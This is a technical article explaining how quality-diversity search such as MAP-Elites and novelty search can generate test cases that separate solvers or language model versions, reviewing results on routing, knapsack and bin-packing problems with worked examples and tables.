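# Quality-Diversity Search for Building AI Test Suites That Separate Models

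## What the method does and how the archive works

Quality-diversity search is a family of algorithms that return a large collection of solutions instead of a single best one. The solutions differ in features the user has chosen, and each is the best the search found of its kind. Most early applications were in robotics and games. Bossek and Neumann (2022), in *Exploring the Feature Space of TSP Instances Using Quality Diversity*, applied the method to benchmarking solvers, which are algorithms for optimisation problems such as finding a short round trip through a set of cities. They generated problem instances on which one solver does well and another badly. The procedure isn't specific to solvers, so it can also collect test cases for AI models, where a test case is one input with a rule for scoring the response.

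### Two versions, one score

People choosing between two versions of a language model often start with a fixed benchmark, and often find that the two totals are almost equal. Similar totals are weak evidence that the versions behave alike. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) used public evaluation records to assemble 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original, each on one task. (Compression stores a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run.) The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right.

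Singh also tested two differently compressed copies of one model on 1,000 items from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. They scored 74.28% and 73.70%. Only the first copy was right on 9.12% of the items, and only the second on 8.54%, so the copies disagreed on 17.66% of the items although their scores differed by just 0.58 percentage points. This was the most extreme of eight combinations of model and benchmark, but across all eight the median disagreement was still 12.7 times the gap between the total scores.

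Two compressed copies of a model are more closely related than two releases usually are. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied six actual updates of open models. Average accuracy rose in every one, but the newer versions still failed on items that the older ones had got right. In one such item, from GSM8K, a teacher gives five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen2.5 correctly gave the week's takings as $7,425. Qwen3, with its reasoning mode off, answered 2,925, which is the total if the five weekday classes are counted once instead of five times.

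Whether replacing a model raises or lowers a score can even depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had language models grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. On one of their two collections, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement from 55.80% to 35.63% under a direct prompt. Under a prompt that works through a list of questions about the passage, the same replacement raised agreement from 38.95% to 45.06%.

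Some of these reversals are no doubt luck, but if they were all real, one could list the items on which two versions disagree. For Singh's word problems, the list would have about 177 items and would be worth reading. However, a fixed benchmark contains only the items its authors happened to write. A reader who finds no disagreements among ten-step problems can't tell whether the versions agree on them or the benchmark has hardly any.

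### What solver researchers ask of a test set

People who work on solvers met this difficulty early, because they had a practical use for knowing where each solver is strong. *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018) surveys the field that grew out of it. For practically every hard problem that researchers have studied intensively, different solvers are best on different instances (the solver literature's word for test cases). Algorithm selection, which Rice considered in 1976, exploits this. Given a set of instances, a set of solvers and a measure of performance, the task is to build a selector that assigns a solver to each instance so that overall performance is as good as possible. The selector uses only features of the instance that take little computation.

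Two reference points bound what a selector can do. The single best solver is the one with the best overall performance on the whole set. The virtual best solver is a hypothetical selector that always picks the right solver. Kerschke and colleagues report that good selectors for combinatorial problems have closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the two. For Singh's compressed copies, the single best scores 74.28%, and a perfect selector would add the 8.54% of items that only the other copy gets right, for a total of 82.82%. The practical ceiling is lower because a selector can't learn to predict which items a copy gets right by luck.

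Training a selector, or just understanding the solvers, requires a suitable test set. Bossek and Neumann require that the solvers perform differently on it and that it cover the feature space, which has one axis for each measurable property used to tell instances apart. Instances on which all solvers tie contain no information about which to choose, and a selector trained only on instances from one corner of the feature space has to guess elsewhere. Early generators of round-trip problems met only the first requirement, because their instances favoured one solver over another but looked, to the naked eye, just like random ones.

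The two demands also apply when someone compares two versions of a language model, even if they don't want to route each question to the better version.

### The loop

*Quality and Diversity Optimization* (Cully and Demiris, 2017) defines a quality-diversity algorithm as one that aims to produce a large collection of solutions that are as diverse and high-performing as possible and cover a chosen descriptor space. A descriptor is the set of values that locates a solution (here, a test case) in that space. Novelty search, an older related method, rewards candidates only for differing from those already found. Quality-diversity algorithms also reward quality, but each candidate competes only against similar ones.

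The simplest quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) set out in about a dozen lines of pseudocode in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. Before the search begins, the user chooses a performance measure and a few features, then divides each feature's range into intervals, which splits the feature space into cells. For a suite meant to tell models apart, the performance measure is a separation score, which measures how differently two or more models perform on a test case.

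1. Seed: generate a batch of random test cases, score them, and put each in its cell. Where several land in one cell, keep the one with the highest score. The test case that currently holds a cell is its elite, and all the elites together are the archive.
2. Select: pick one occupied cell at random, every occupied cell having the same chance, and take its elite as the parent.
3. Mutate: copy the parent and change the copy at random. (Some variants also combine two parents.)
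4. Compute the descriptor of the new test case, which determines its cell, and compute its separation score.
5. Compare it with the elite of that cell, if there is one.
6. Replace or discard: if the cell is empty, the new case goes in whatever its score. If it beats the elite, it takes the cell and the old elite is gone. Otherwise the algorithm throws the new case away. Then return to the selection step, until the budget runs out.

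The core has hardly moved since. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the same cycle of selecting, varying, evaluating and inserting.

In Mouret and Clune's pseudocode, a new case must score strictly higher than the elite to replace it; in Bossek and Neumann's version, a tie is enough. This difference matters more for language models than for most solvers, because ties are common when the score is a count of right answers but should be uncommon when it is a ratio of tour lengths. Under the strict rule, a cell keeps the first case to reach a given score until a better one is found. If a tie is enough, equally good cases can keep replacing each other, which at least gives the search new parents to work from.

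### Six insertions by hand

This example compares two versions of a language model, A and B, on arithmetic word problems. The features are the number of reasoning steps (1–2, 3–4 or 5–6) and the share of the text that is irrelevant to the answer (under a third, one to two thirds, or more). Each feature has three ranges, so the grid is 3 × 3. Each version answers each problem ten times, and the problem's score is the absolute difference between the two versions' shares of right answers. The numbers below are invented.

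| Candidate | Where it comes from | Steps | Irrelevant text | A right | B right | Score | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | random seed | 2 | 10% | 10 | 9 | 0.1 | enters an empty cell |
| 2 | random seed | 4 | 20% | 8 | 6 | 0.2 | enters an empty cell |
| 3 | candidate 2 plus filler | 4 | 45% | 7 | 4 | 0.3 | enters an empty cell |
| 4 | candidate 1 with new numbers | 2 | 10% | 10 | 10 | 0.0 | loses to candidate 1 |
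| 5 | candidate 3 minus some filler | 4 | 30% | 9 | 4 | 0.5 | replaces candidate 2 |
| 6 | candidate 3 plus one step | 5 | 40% | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | enters an empty cell |

The archive now looks like this:

| Irrelevant text | 1–2 steps | 3–4 steps | 5–6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| over two thirds | empty | empty | empty |
| one to two thirds | empty | 0.3 (candidate 3) | 0.1 (candidate 6) |
| under a third | 0.1 (candidate 1) | 0.5 (candidate 5) | empty |

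Candidate 6 survives with a score of 0.1 while candidate 2, with 0.2, is gone. That looks unfair until one remembers that they never competed. Candidate 6 is the best five-step problem so far, and it will stay until a better one with a similar amount of filler turns up. (A difference of one answer in ten could also arise from asking the same model twice, so nobody should read anything into it yet.)

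Candidate 5 descends from candidate 2, the case it replaced, but its parent sat in a neighbouring cell. The search therefore found a better case for one cell by going through another. Mouret and Clune think this is a large part of why searching all the cells at once helps. When they evolved small neural networks for a pattern-recognition task, most elites had parents from a nearby region of the grid, but the full lineages they traced ranged far across it.

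### The same example with 400 cells

At full size, the example has 400 cells, with 20 columns for problems of 1 to 20 reasoning steps and 20 rows for the share of irrelevant text, in bands of five percentage points. A program builds each problem by generating a chain of calculations, putting them into sentences, and inserting other sentences that are irrelevant to the answer. Its calculations also give the right answer.

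Some cells may be impossible to fill. Suppose each step takes 15 words to state and the program caps a problem at 2,000 words. A 20-step problem then needs 300 words for its steps, so filler can make up at most 85% of its text. The same calculation across the grid rules out 21 cells with many steps and more than 90% filler, and leaves 379.

Mouret and Clune say that MAP-Elites is unnecessary where one can step directly through the feature space, because one could then search it exhaustively. That applies to this example, since the program can generate a seven-step problem with about 30% filler on request. Filling the grid therefore takes no search. Search is needed only to find a high separation score inside each cell, among the endless problems that share a length and a share of filler but differ in their numbers, operations and placement of distractions. MAP-Elites should therefore be compared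 with a simple baseline that writes 25 random problems for every cell and keeps the one with the highest score. If MAP-Elites can't do better with the same number of model responses, it isn't worth using. The case for it is stronger when a feature is hard to specify in advance and can only be measured afterwards.

Collecting responses takes the most resources. Testing 25 candidates for each of 400 cells, with ten answers from each of the two versions, requires 200,000 responses. Cully and Demiris describe repeating the MAP-Elites loop several million times, and even one million candidates would require 20 million responses. Much smaller runs are possible, though. Mouret and Clune used a few hundred trials on a physical robot arm with a 64-cell grid, and their preliminary data looked encouraging.

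### Coverage and QD-score

Coverage is the share of cells that hold a test case. In the small grid it is 4 out of 9, or 44%. Papers differ in the number they divide by. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) uses the total number of cells. Mouret and Clune use the number of cells that can be filled, which they estimate by counting the cells that any run of any algorithm filled. An archive with all 379 feasible word-problem cells filled has a coverage of just under 95% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

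The location of the empty cells also matters, which is why Cully and Demiris list evenness of coverage as a separate criterion. Forty empty cells scattered over the large grid are a minor problem, but if those forty make up the entire columns for 19 and 20 steps, the suite doesn't test models on the longest problems.

The QD-score adds up the scores of all the elites, with empty cells counting as zero:

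QD-score = Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₜ

where t is the number of cells and Qᵢ is the highest score that the search found in cell i. For the small grid this is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.0. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, give a good illustration of why coverage alone won't do. They evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze, on a grid of 1,024 cells with a top score of 1,000 in each. Most MAP-Elites runs on their easiest maze finished between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs came in at 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000, and all three had filled every single cell. Many of those cells held robots that drove around inside a dead end.

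Because the QD-score is a sum, very different archives can have the same score. With separation scores between 0 and 1, an archive with 400 cells at 0.1 and an archive with 40 cells at 1.0 and the rest empty both get a QD-score of 40. The first might be all noise, while the second contains 40 problems that one version always solves and the other never does. So it helps to see coverage alongside the QD-score, and preferably the map itself.

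Negative scores also complicate the sum. If the separation score is positive where A is ahead and negative where B is, filling an empty cell with a negative case lowers the sum, so the archive would score higher with the cell left empty. *Benchmarking Quality-Diversity Algorithms on Neuroevolution for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) rescales each score before adding, by subtracting the minimum score and dividing by the difference between the maximum and the minimum. Totals rescaled this way are comparable between two archives only if both use the same minimum and maximum.

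### A map instead of a winner

An ordinary evolutionary search runs a similar cycle of copying, changing and comparing, but it keeps a small population in which all members compete with one another, and it returns only the best one. From the six candidates above, it would return candidate 5, a four-step problem on which A beats B by five answers in ten. That result doesn't show what happens at two steps or at five. Bossek and Neumann object to the waste in this approach as much as to its narrowness. In one earlier study of strong round-trip solvers, the search had a budget of 48 hours of computing time to produce a single instance, and it discarded every intermediate instance.

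An ordinary search can also keep an archive, and Bossek and Neumann added one to the competing algorithms in their experiments to make the comparison fair. The archive keeps intermediate cases that the search would otherwise discard, but it doesn't change where the search goes, because the parents still come from the small population. In MAP-Elites the parents come from the archive, so a poor elite is chosen as a parent as often as an excellent one.

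Spreading the search over many cells can leave weaker solutions in each one. When Mouret and Clune evolved simulated soft robots, MAP-Elites filled far more of the grid than ordinary evolutionary search, but its elites fell further short of the best known solutions for their cells, counting only the cells each method filled. They attribute this to dividing the same number of trials among vastly more cells, and guess that longer runs would close the gap. They also call their paper a preliminary draft and say they will redo the experiments, so it is a better authority on the algorithm than on its performance. The trade-off seems right for a test suite, which needs a variety of problems more than it needs one excellent problem and its near-copies.

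Researchers have tested the method thoroughly on solvers, especially those for routing problems, but only partly on AI models. Two versions of the same model are hard to separate because they are so similar.

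## What it achieved with solvers for routing and packing problems

Researchers evolved test instances for solvers long before they used quality-diversity search for this. The usual evolutionary search kept the instances on which a chosen solver beat its rivals by the widest margin. It found large performance gaps, but separate runs could produce nearly identical instances.

Several groups tried to generate more varied instances. In *Feature-Based Diversity Optimization for Problem Instance Classification*, Gao, Nallaperuma and Neumann (2015) required each instance to be hard enough (or easy enough) for the solver, then favoured those whose features differed from the rest. Their sets covered more of the feature space than those of older generators. Kate Smith-Miles and colleagues used instance space analysis, which projects the features of known instances onto a plane, marks the areas where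 each solver does well, and evolves new instances to fill the gaps. This adds variety, but the solvers may well tie on the new instances.

In *A Framework for Generating Informative Benchmark Instances*, Dang, Akgün and colleagues (2022) worried that competitions rank solvers on a fixed set of instances and so reveal only by chance where a generally strong solver does badly. Their system lets users describe valid instances as a set of constraints, then searches directly for instances that are easy for one solver and difficult for another. It keeps no grid of instance features, so users can't see which kinds of instance the search has neglected.

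Bossek and Neumann put both demands into one loop by using MAP-Elites.

### Round trips through 100 cities

The instances are sets of cities, represented as points in a square, and the larger experiment compares two simple ways of building a round trip. Both methods start from a random city and add one city at a time, placing it where it lengthens the tour least. Farthest insertion picks the city farthest from the current tour, and nearest insertion picks the closest. The separation score is the tour length from the solver that the search should favour, divided by the tour length from the other solver. A score below 1 means the favoured solver found the shorter tour, and lower is better. Because the starting city is random, each length is a mean over five runs.

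The features describe how the cities clump together. The three-neighbour pair is based on a drawing with an arrow from each city to its three nearest neighbours. Its features are the number of separate pieces in the drawing and the size of the largest group in which every city can be reached from every other by following the arrows. The five-neighbour pair uses arrows to the five nearest neighbours. Its features are the number of such groups and the median depth of a city in the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network that connects all the cities. These features take a limited number of separate values, so each combination of values is its own cell and nobody has to choose where to divide the axes.

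Bossek and Neumann compared MAP-Elites with ordinary evolutionary searches and two diversity-focused ones, which keep 50 instances that meet a minimum ratio and select among them for spread in the feature space. They gave every algorithm an archive, as the previous section explained. Each algorithm ran 30 times in each setting, with a million evaluations per run. The table gives the mean number of cells filled and the median ratio over all stored instances. The ordinary search shown has a population of 50, and the diversity-focused search shown is whichever of the two filled more cells.

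| Favoured solver | Feature pair | Ordinary search | Diversity-focused search | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest insertion | three-neighbour | 528 cells, 0.70 | 977 cells, 0.73 | 1,043 cells, 0.64 |
| Nearest insertion | three-neighbour | 523 cells, 0.98 | 890 cells, 0.98 | 1,030 cells, 0.93 |
| Farthest insertion | five-neighbour | 824 cells, 0.64 | 2,336 cells, 0.70 | 1,924 cells, 0.61 |
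| Nearest insertion | five-neighbour | 329 cells, 0.99 | 1,140 cells, 0.99 | 1,780 cells, 0.97 |

MAP-Elites filled the most cells in three of the four settings and had the best median in all four. In the third row, the diversity-focused search filled 21% more cells than MAP-Elites, but its instances separated the solvers less well. On its median instance, farthest insertion's tour was 30% shorter than its rival's, compared with 39% shorter on the median instance from MAP-Elites.

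The nearest-insertion rows again show why coverage has to be read alongside the scores, since any instance can fill an empty cell, even one on which the wrong solver wins. An ordinary search that keeps one instance at a time had a median ratio of 1.02 on the five-neighbour pair, so the solver it was meant to favour did worse on more than half of its stored instances. MAP-Elites lowered the median only to 0.97. For a suite of word problems, counting the cells whose separation score passes some minimum would be more informative than plain coverage.

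Much of the coverage came from the mutations. Each algorithm ran once with a narrow set, which nudges some cities or moves them to random places, and once with a wide set, which also makes drastic changes such as pulling all the cities within some radius towards a centre. In the third setting, MAP-Elites filled 1,924 cells with the wide set but only 842 with the narrow one, hardly more than the 824 that the ordinary search filled with the wide set. The choice mattered far less on the three-neighbour pair, where MAP-Elites filled 895 cells with the narrow set and 1,043 with the wide one. Bossek and Neumann explain that random instances are already well spread over the three-neighbour grid, but in the five-neighbour grid they are all in one corner, and small changes don't move them out of it. Since an archive can only keep what the mutations produce, the choice of mutations will also matter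 a good deal when mutating text.

### Why a narrow search finds the largest gap

The ordinary search with a single parent found the most extreme instance in each of these four settings. In the two that favoured farthest insertion, its best ratio was 0.53 both times, while MAP-Elites reached 0.56 and 0.55. In the other two, the single-parent search's best ratios were 0.77 and 0.78, while MAP-Elites reached 0.80 and 0.81.

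As with Mouret and Clune's soft robots, the divided budget explains most of this. Large gaps come from many small improvements in succession, each of which takes many failed attempts. In the last setting of the table, the single-parent search spread its million candidates over about 268 cells, or about 3,700 per cell on average. MAP-Elites spread the same number over 1,780 cells, or about 560 per cell. In one run of the single-parent search, a single cell received 310,009 candidates, while no cell in any MAP-Elites run received more than 5,240. Bossek and Neumann also found that cells with more candidates had better final ratios, and that the relationship was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of candidates.

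Concentration can also leave a search stuck. The single-parent search replaces its parent only with a child that is at least as good. Such children are rare when the search favours nearest insertion, so most of the million candidates are one mutation away from the same few parents. On the five-neighbour pair, this search filled 804 cells when favouring farthest insertion but only 268 when favouring nearest insertion. MAP-Elites, which draws parents from the whole archive, filled 1,924 cells when favouring farthest insertion and 1,780 when favouring nearest insertion.

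I expect the second effect to matter more for versions A and B of a language model, since cases that favour the generally weaker version are probably rare. A developer who wants one dramatic example of B failing would still do better with a narrow search.

### 500 cities and 48 hours

A million evaluations is impractical when each one takes seconds or minutes, so Bossek and Neumann repeated the comparison with two leading solvers, EAX (a genetic algorithm) and LKH (a local search), on instances with 500 cities. Each 48-hour run of the instance search evaluated at most about 2,000 candidates.

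These solvers usually find the shortest tour, so the score compares their speed. Each solver runs three times on an instance, and the score is the ratio of the two solvers' mean times. A run that fails to find the optimum within 180 seconds counts as 1,800 seconds. One failure therefore raises a solver's mean to at least 600 seconds, so when the other solver is quick, the ratio mostly reflects how many of the three runs failed. That makes it cruder than a ratio of tour lengths and closer to a count of a language model's wrong answers.

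| Favoured solver | Feature pair | Single-parent search | Population of 50 | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAX | three-neighbour | 391 cells, 0.82 | 443 cells, 0.99 | 878 cells, 0.85 |
| LKH | three-neighbour | 574 cells, 0.33 | 712 cells, 0.34 | 883 cells, 0.36 |
| EAX | five-neighbour | 129 cells, 0.38 | 117 cells, 0.30 | 281 cells, 0.42 |
| LKH | five-neighbour | 135 cells, 0.29 | 138 cells, 0.31 | 354 cells, 0.38 |

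MAP-Elites filled 2.0 to 2.6 times as many cells as its best rival in three settings, but only 1.24 times as many in the fourth (second row). Its median was worse than the best rival's in all four settings. The gap was sometimes small (0.36 against 0.33) and once fairly large (0.42 against 0.30).

Despite its worse medians, MAP-Elites seems to have found at least as many strongly separating instances as either rival, along with many weaker ones that worsen the median. In the third row, half of its 281 cells, about 140, have a ratio of 0.42 or lower, which is more cells than either rival filled in total.

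Still, the search had little chance to improve the instances it found. On the three-neighbour pair, 2,000 candidates for some 880 filled cells is little more than two per cell, so many of the elites must be the first instance that landed in their cell. The result is closer to a broad sample than to a collection of optimised instances. With the same budget, the 20 × 20 grid of word problems would get five candidates per cell, which would require 40,000 responses if each version answers every problem ten times. The setting with 2,000 candidates is therefore a better guide to what a search on language models can achieve than the one with a million evaluations.

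Instances that separate the solvers well can also be slow to evaluate. If LKH fails three times in a row, those runs alone take nine minutes, so 48 hours allows only 320 such evaluations in sequence. Evaluating language models will be slow for a similar reason if the problems that separate two versions are those on which one of them writes at great length.

Another group has since reproduced the advantage in coverage. *MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) used Bossek and Neumann's method as a baseline for its own generator, with 50-city instances, five simple tour-building methods and a budget of 5,000 evaluations. The baseline filled 25% of the grid, against about 3.5% for two older evolutionary methods. If the older methods kept only their final populations, as they did originally, part of that difference arises because the instances they discarded weren't counted. The separation between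 the best and the worst solver was practically the same for all three methods. Gungordu and colleagues had a reason to prefer a weak baseline, which makes the 25% more believable. Their own generator, in which a language model writes the code that creates and changes instances, filled 33% of the grid, and its instances separated the solvers by about a third more. Some cells can't be filled at all, as in the word-problem grid.

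### Novelty search with a performance term

MAP-Elites needs a grid. Marrero, Segredo and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Diverse and Discriminatory Sets of Instances using Novelty Search*, do without one. Most of their experiments concern the knapsack problem: given items with weights and profits, choose those that bring the most profit without exceeding a weight limit. Their search picks one target solver per run and gives each instance the score

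f = φ · p + (1 − φ) · s

where p is the performance gap, meaning the target's mean profit minus that of the best other solver, and s is the novelty, meaning the average distance in feature space from the instance to its nearest neighbours among those already found (they use three). The weight φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1 the search cares only about the gap, and at φ = 0 it is pure novelty search.

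In an invented example with φ = 0.85, the search compares two candidates. On candidate X, the target beats its best rival by 20, and X's average distance to its neighbours is 14. Its score is 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × 14 = 19.1. Candidate Y has a slightly larger gap, 21, but is nearly a copy of something already stored, at a distance of 1. Its score is 0.85 × 21 + 0.15 × 1 = 18.0, so the search prefers X, though it would prefer Y if φ were 1.

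The earlier paper *A novelty-search approach to filling an instance-space with diverse and discriminatory instances* (Marrero, Segredo and colleagues, 2022) tested eight values of the weight φ. With φ = 1 the instances formed a few tight clusters, and with φ = 0.6 they spread over most of the map. As φ fell further, coverage kept rising, but the areas where different solvers win began to overlap. A good value probably has to be found separately for each problem, because the formula adds a distance between features to a difference in profit, and these have no common unit.

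MAP-Elites keeps only the instance with the largest gap in each cell of its grid, while this search can keep several neighbouring instances with gaps of different sizes. Marrero and colleagues want the small gaps too, since they show where a solver's advantage fades out.

The number of instances the method returns should be treated with some caution, though. For three of the best knapsack solvers, it produced 87,492 instances of 1,000 items each, most of them in areas that existing benchmarks don't cover. Two of these solvers finish in milliseconds, so the scores were tiny, and Marrero and colleagues lowered the minimum distance between stored instances from 3 to 0.0000001 to avoid discarding most candidates. At that setting, almost anything except an exact duplicate counts as new, so many of the 87,492 instances could be near-copies. The coverage of new areas is still a real finding.

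### Eight features and 10,000 evaluations

Marrero and colleagues also compared their novelty search with MAP-Elites, using four simple rules for filling a knapsack, such as "take the lightest items first". Both methods described instances by eight features, including the weight limit and the smallest and largest profit, and were limited to 10,000 evaluations per run. To measure how uniformly the instances covered the space, the researchers mapped them onto a plane, divided it into a 25 × 25 grid, and compared their distribution over the squares with a perfectly even spread, which would score 1. Novelty search scored 0.69 and MAP-Elites 0.64.

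That MAP-Elites result is for a grid with 15 bins on each of the eight axes, which makes 15⁸ cells, or 2,562,890,625. Even if 10,000 candidates all landed in different cells, they would fill only 0.0004% of the grid. The main problem is that MAP-Elites improves its elites through competition within cells, and here there is almost none. If the candidates fell on the grid at random, the chance that any two would share a cell during the entire run would be about 2%. The low coverage of the grid matters less, because the comparison measured coverage on the plane.

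A mutation changed on average one of the 100 numbers in an instance, so a child will often have stayed in its parent's cell and competed with it there. But with thousands of occupied cells, the algorithm rarely picks the same parent twice. It behaves like thousands of separate searches with one or two attempts each, so the performance gap has very little influence on the archive's final contents.

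The table shows how quickly this happens as features are added, with 15 bins per axis and 10,000 candidates.

| Features | Cells | Candidates per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 225 | 44 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 3 |
| 4 | 50,625 | 0.2 |
| 8 | about 2.6 billion | 0.000004 |

With this budget, the 400-cell word-problem grid would get 25 candidates per cell. Adding a third feature with 20 bands would cut that to 1.25. Newer algorithms haven't removed this difficulty. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still describes current quality-diversity methods as typically limited to few dimensions.

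So we can't learn much from the comparison about MAP-Elites on a sensible grid. The two methods are also closer than they look from the headline figures. Marrero and colleagues tried six resolutions, and with 20 bins per axis MAP-Elites scored 0.688 against 0.694 for novelty search. I'd call that a tie on coverage, because the measure itself varies by more than the difference. The same novelty-search instances scored 0.79 in another comparison in the article, presumably because the projection depends on which other instances are in the data.

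MAP-Elites also never found an instance that favoured the weakest rule, which takes items in whatever order they come, while novelty search found 123. The oversized grid may explain this too, because a search with so little competition inside its cells has no good way to work towards rare wins. In *Generating Diverse and Discriminatory Knapsack Instances by Searching for Novelty*, Marrero, Segredo and colleagues (2023) later measured novelty in a space with fewer dimensions, which reached parts of the map that a search over the full set of features missed.

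### Solvers that differ in one parameter

The insertion methods and the knapsack rules are different algorithms, but one experiment by Marrero and colleagues compares solvers that are nearly alike, as two versions of a language model may be. Its four solvers are copies of one evolutionary algorithm that differ only in the crossover rate, which governs how often the algorithm combines two parent solutions to make a new one. The rates were 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. Each solver ran ten times on every instance, and a statistical test determined whether the difference in profit was significant.

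The table shows how often the target solver significantly beat each rival on instances evolved to favour the target, when novelty was measured by difference in features.

| Target's rate | against 0.7 | against 0.8 | against 0.9 | against 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | – | 87 of 90 | 69 of 90 | 25 of 90 |
| 0.8 | 100 of 101 | – | 77 of 101 | 21 of 101 |
| 0.9 | 107 of 110 | 87 of 110 | – | 18 of 110 |
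| 1.0 | 21 of 80 | 61 of 80 | 76 of 80 | – |

All the other comparisons were draws, meaning that the test found no significant difference.

A search can separate solvers that share all their code and differ only in their settings. It found 87 instances on which a solver with a rate of 0.7 beat one with a rate of 0.8, and 100 on which the reverse was true. But the results were very uneven. The solvers with rates of 0.7 and 1.0 had the most different settings, yet they were hard to separate in either direction, so the size of a change to a system is apparently a poor guide to how differently it will behave.

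The search clearly separated solvers 0.9 and 1.0, but mostly in one direction. It succeeded on 76 of 80 instances when the target was a win for 1.0, and on 18 of 110 when the target was a win for 0.9. If version B of a model is a general improvement on A, a search for problems on which B wins might likewise go well, while a search for regressions, which are usually what the developer needs to know about, returns mostly draws.

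Draws were even more common when Marrero and colleagues defined novelty by the solvers' results instead of by features. In the comparison of 1.0 against 0.8, 108 of 209 instances showed no significant difference. Over all the pairs, about 60% of comparisons were draws, compared with about a third when novelty was defined by features and about a quarter when the search ignored novelty and optimized only for the gap. The definition is probably part of the reason. An instance on which all four solvers earn 30,000 is far from one on which they all earn 20,000, so it counts as novel even though it doesn't separate the solvers. A suite builder who defined novelty by the scores of A and B would have the same problem, because a question that both versions always get wrong is far from one that both always get right.

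The target did not lose significantly in any of these comparisons, which is somewhat suspicious. If most of the draws were true ties, tests on fresh runs should have produced a few dozen significant losses by chance. Either the target was slightly better almost everywhere, or the tests reused the runs used to select the instances.

With the four simple rules there were no draws, and the target beat all three rivals on each of the 1,606 instances that the feature-based search evolved. Those rules always give the same answer to the same instance, so any gap the search finds is real. A language model's responses can vary from one attempt to the next, so a gap may be due to chance. Two closely related versions of such a model are harder still to separate, because they are also likely to draw.

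### The solver that never won

In bin packing, items of various sizes arrive in a fixed order, and the solver must fit them into as few bins as possible. Marrero and colleagues ran their search ten times for each of four simple solvers. Best fit puts each item into the bin where it leaves the least space, first fit uses the first bin with room, and worst fit uses the emptiest bin. Next fit considers only the bin it opened last.

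The search found 2,342 instances that separate the solvers. Best fit won 1,476 of them, first fit 855, worst fit 11, and next fit none.

Next fit is the best choice for some instances, but they are hard to find. Alissa, Sim and Hart (2022) generated 4,000 random instances in *Automated Algorithm Selection: from Feature-Based to Feature-Free Approaches*, and next fit won none of them. The same researchers had earlier evolved four sets of instances with a search that only widened the gap in favour of one solver, and each set contains 1,000 instances that next fit wins. One set has the same specification that Marrero and colleagues used, with 120 items of sizes from 20 to 100 and bins that hold 150. The space that the novelty search explored therefore contained at least 1,000 instances that next fit wins. Alissa and colleagues told Marrero's group that finding them had taken significant computational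 effort.

The choice of features may be part of the reason. All ten describe the sizes of the items, using averages, extremes and the shares of large and small items, and none describes their order. Shuffling the items leaves every feature unchanged but can make next fit do much better or worse. Rewarding novelty in these features therefore does not guide the search towards orderings that suit next fit.

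If a search over word problems finds hundreds of cases where A beats B and none where B beats A, that is weak evidence that B has no strengths. The evidence is stronger if a narrow search, aimed only at wins for B and given a large budget, also finds none. The two kinds of search complement each other here. The novelty search covered the feature space much more evenly than the earlier evolved sets did (0.56 against 0.35 on the uniformity measure), but it missed the wins for next fit that those sets contain.

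### What made the task tractable

All of these results come from problems that suit the method unusually well.

- A program computes the features from the instance itself, exactly and at little cost, and for many round-trip features researchers have worked out the lowest and highest possible values. The number of steps in a generated word problem is nearly as convenient. Its topic, or how misleading its wording is, can't be computed in this way.
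- Nobody disputes the quality of an answer. Adding up the distances gives the length of a tour, and an exact solver supplied the shortest possible tour for every 500-city instance. The word problems come with a right answer because a program builds them, but many things people want to test in language models don't have one.
- Runs are cheap. The 100-city experiment involved ten algorithms, four settings and 30 repetitions of a million evaluations, which makes 1.2 billion evaluations, each with ten tours to build. At ten answers from each of two versions, the same experiment on language models would need 24 billion responses.
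- Any change to an instance gives another valid instance. Wherever a city moves, there is still a shortest round trip. A random change to the text of a word problem can leave it with no answer or with two.
- Tour lengths vary almost continuously, so a mutation that helps slightly gets a slightly better score and the search can build on it. With ten answers per version, the difference between A and B can take only 21 values, from ten more right answers for A to ten more for B, and many small improvements would leave the score where it was.

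## Choosing the features and the grid

The features determine which differences between models a suite can show. In the bin-packing experiment, the features left out the order of the items, which may be why the search found no wins for next fit. Similarly, if models A and B differ mainly in how they handle a misleading sentence in a word problem, but the axes measure reasoning steps and total length, the problems that expose the difference may be scattered across the grid, with no axis showing what they have in common.

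### Inputs, responses or scores

An axis can measure the input, the models' responses to it, or the scores those responses get.

The running example uses two features of the input, the number of reasoning steps and the share of irrelevant text. Both are available before any model answers, so they don't depend on which models take the test. A problem with seven steps and 30% filler will be in the same cell when someone later compares B with a version C, so the two maps can be compared cell by cell. The drawback is that somebody has to think of the right features.

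Features of the response can capture things the input doesn't reveal, such as an answer's length or whether it shows its working. In *DeepHyperion*, an early use of MAP-Elites to test neural networks, Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) tried both input and response features. Their search looked for inputs on which a network fails or comes close to failing. In one experiment the network steered a simulated car, and the test cases were roads. Some axes described the road (the number of turns, the tightest curve) and others described the driving (how much the steering angle varied, the car's average distance from the centre of its lane). With the two driving axes, the search found failures in an average of 53.4 cells per run, more than with any other pair they tried.

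Part of that success comes from an overlap between the score and one of the driving axes. The search scored each road by how far the car strayed from the centre of the lane, and the axis measures the average of that distance. Spreading out along the axis therefore already leads the search to roads on which the car drives badly.

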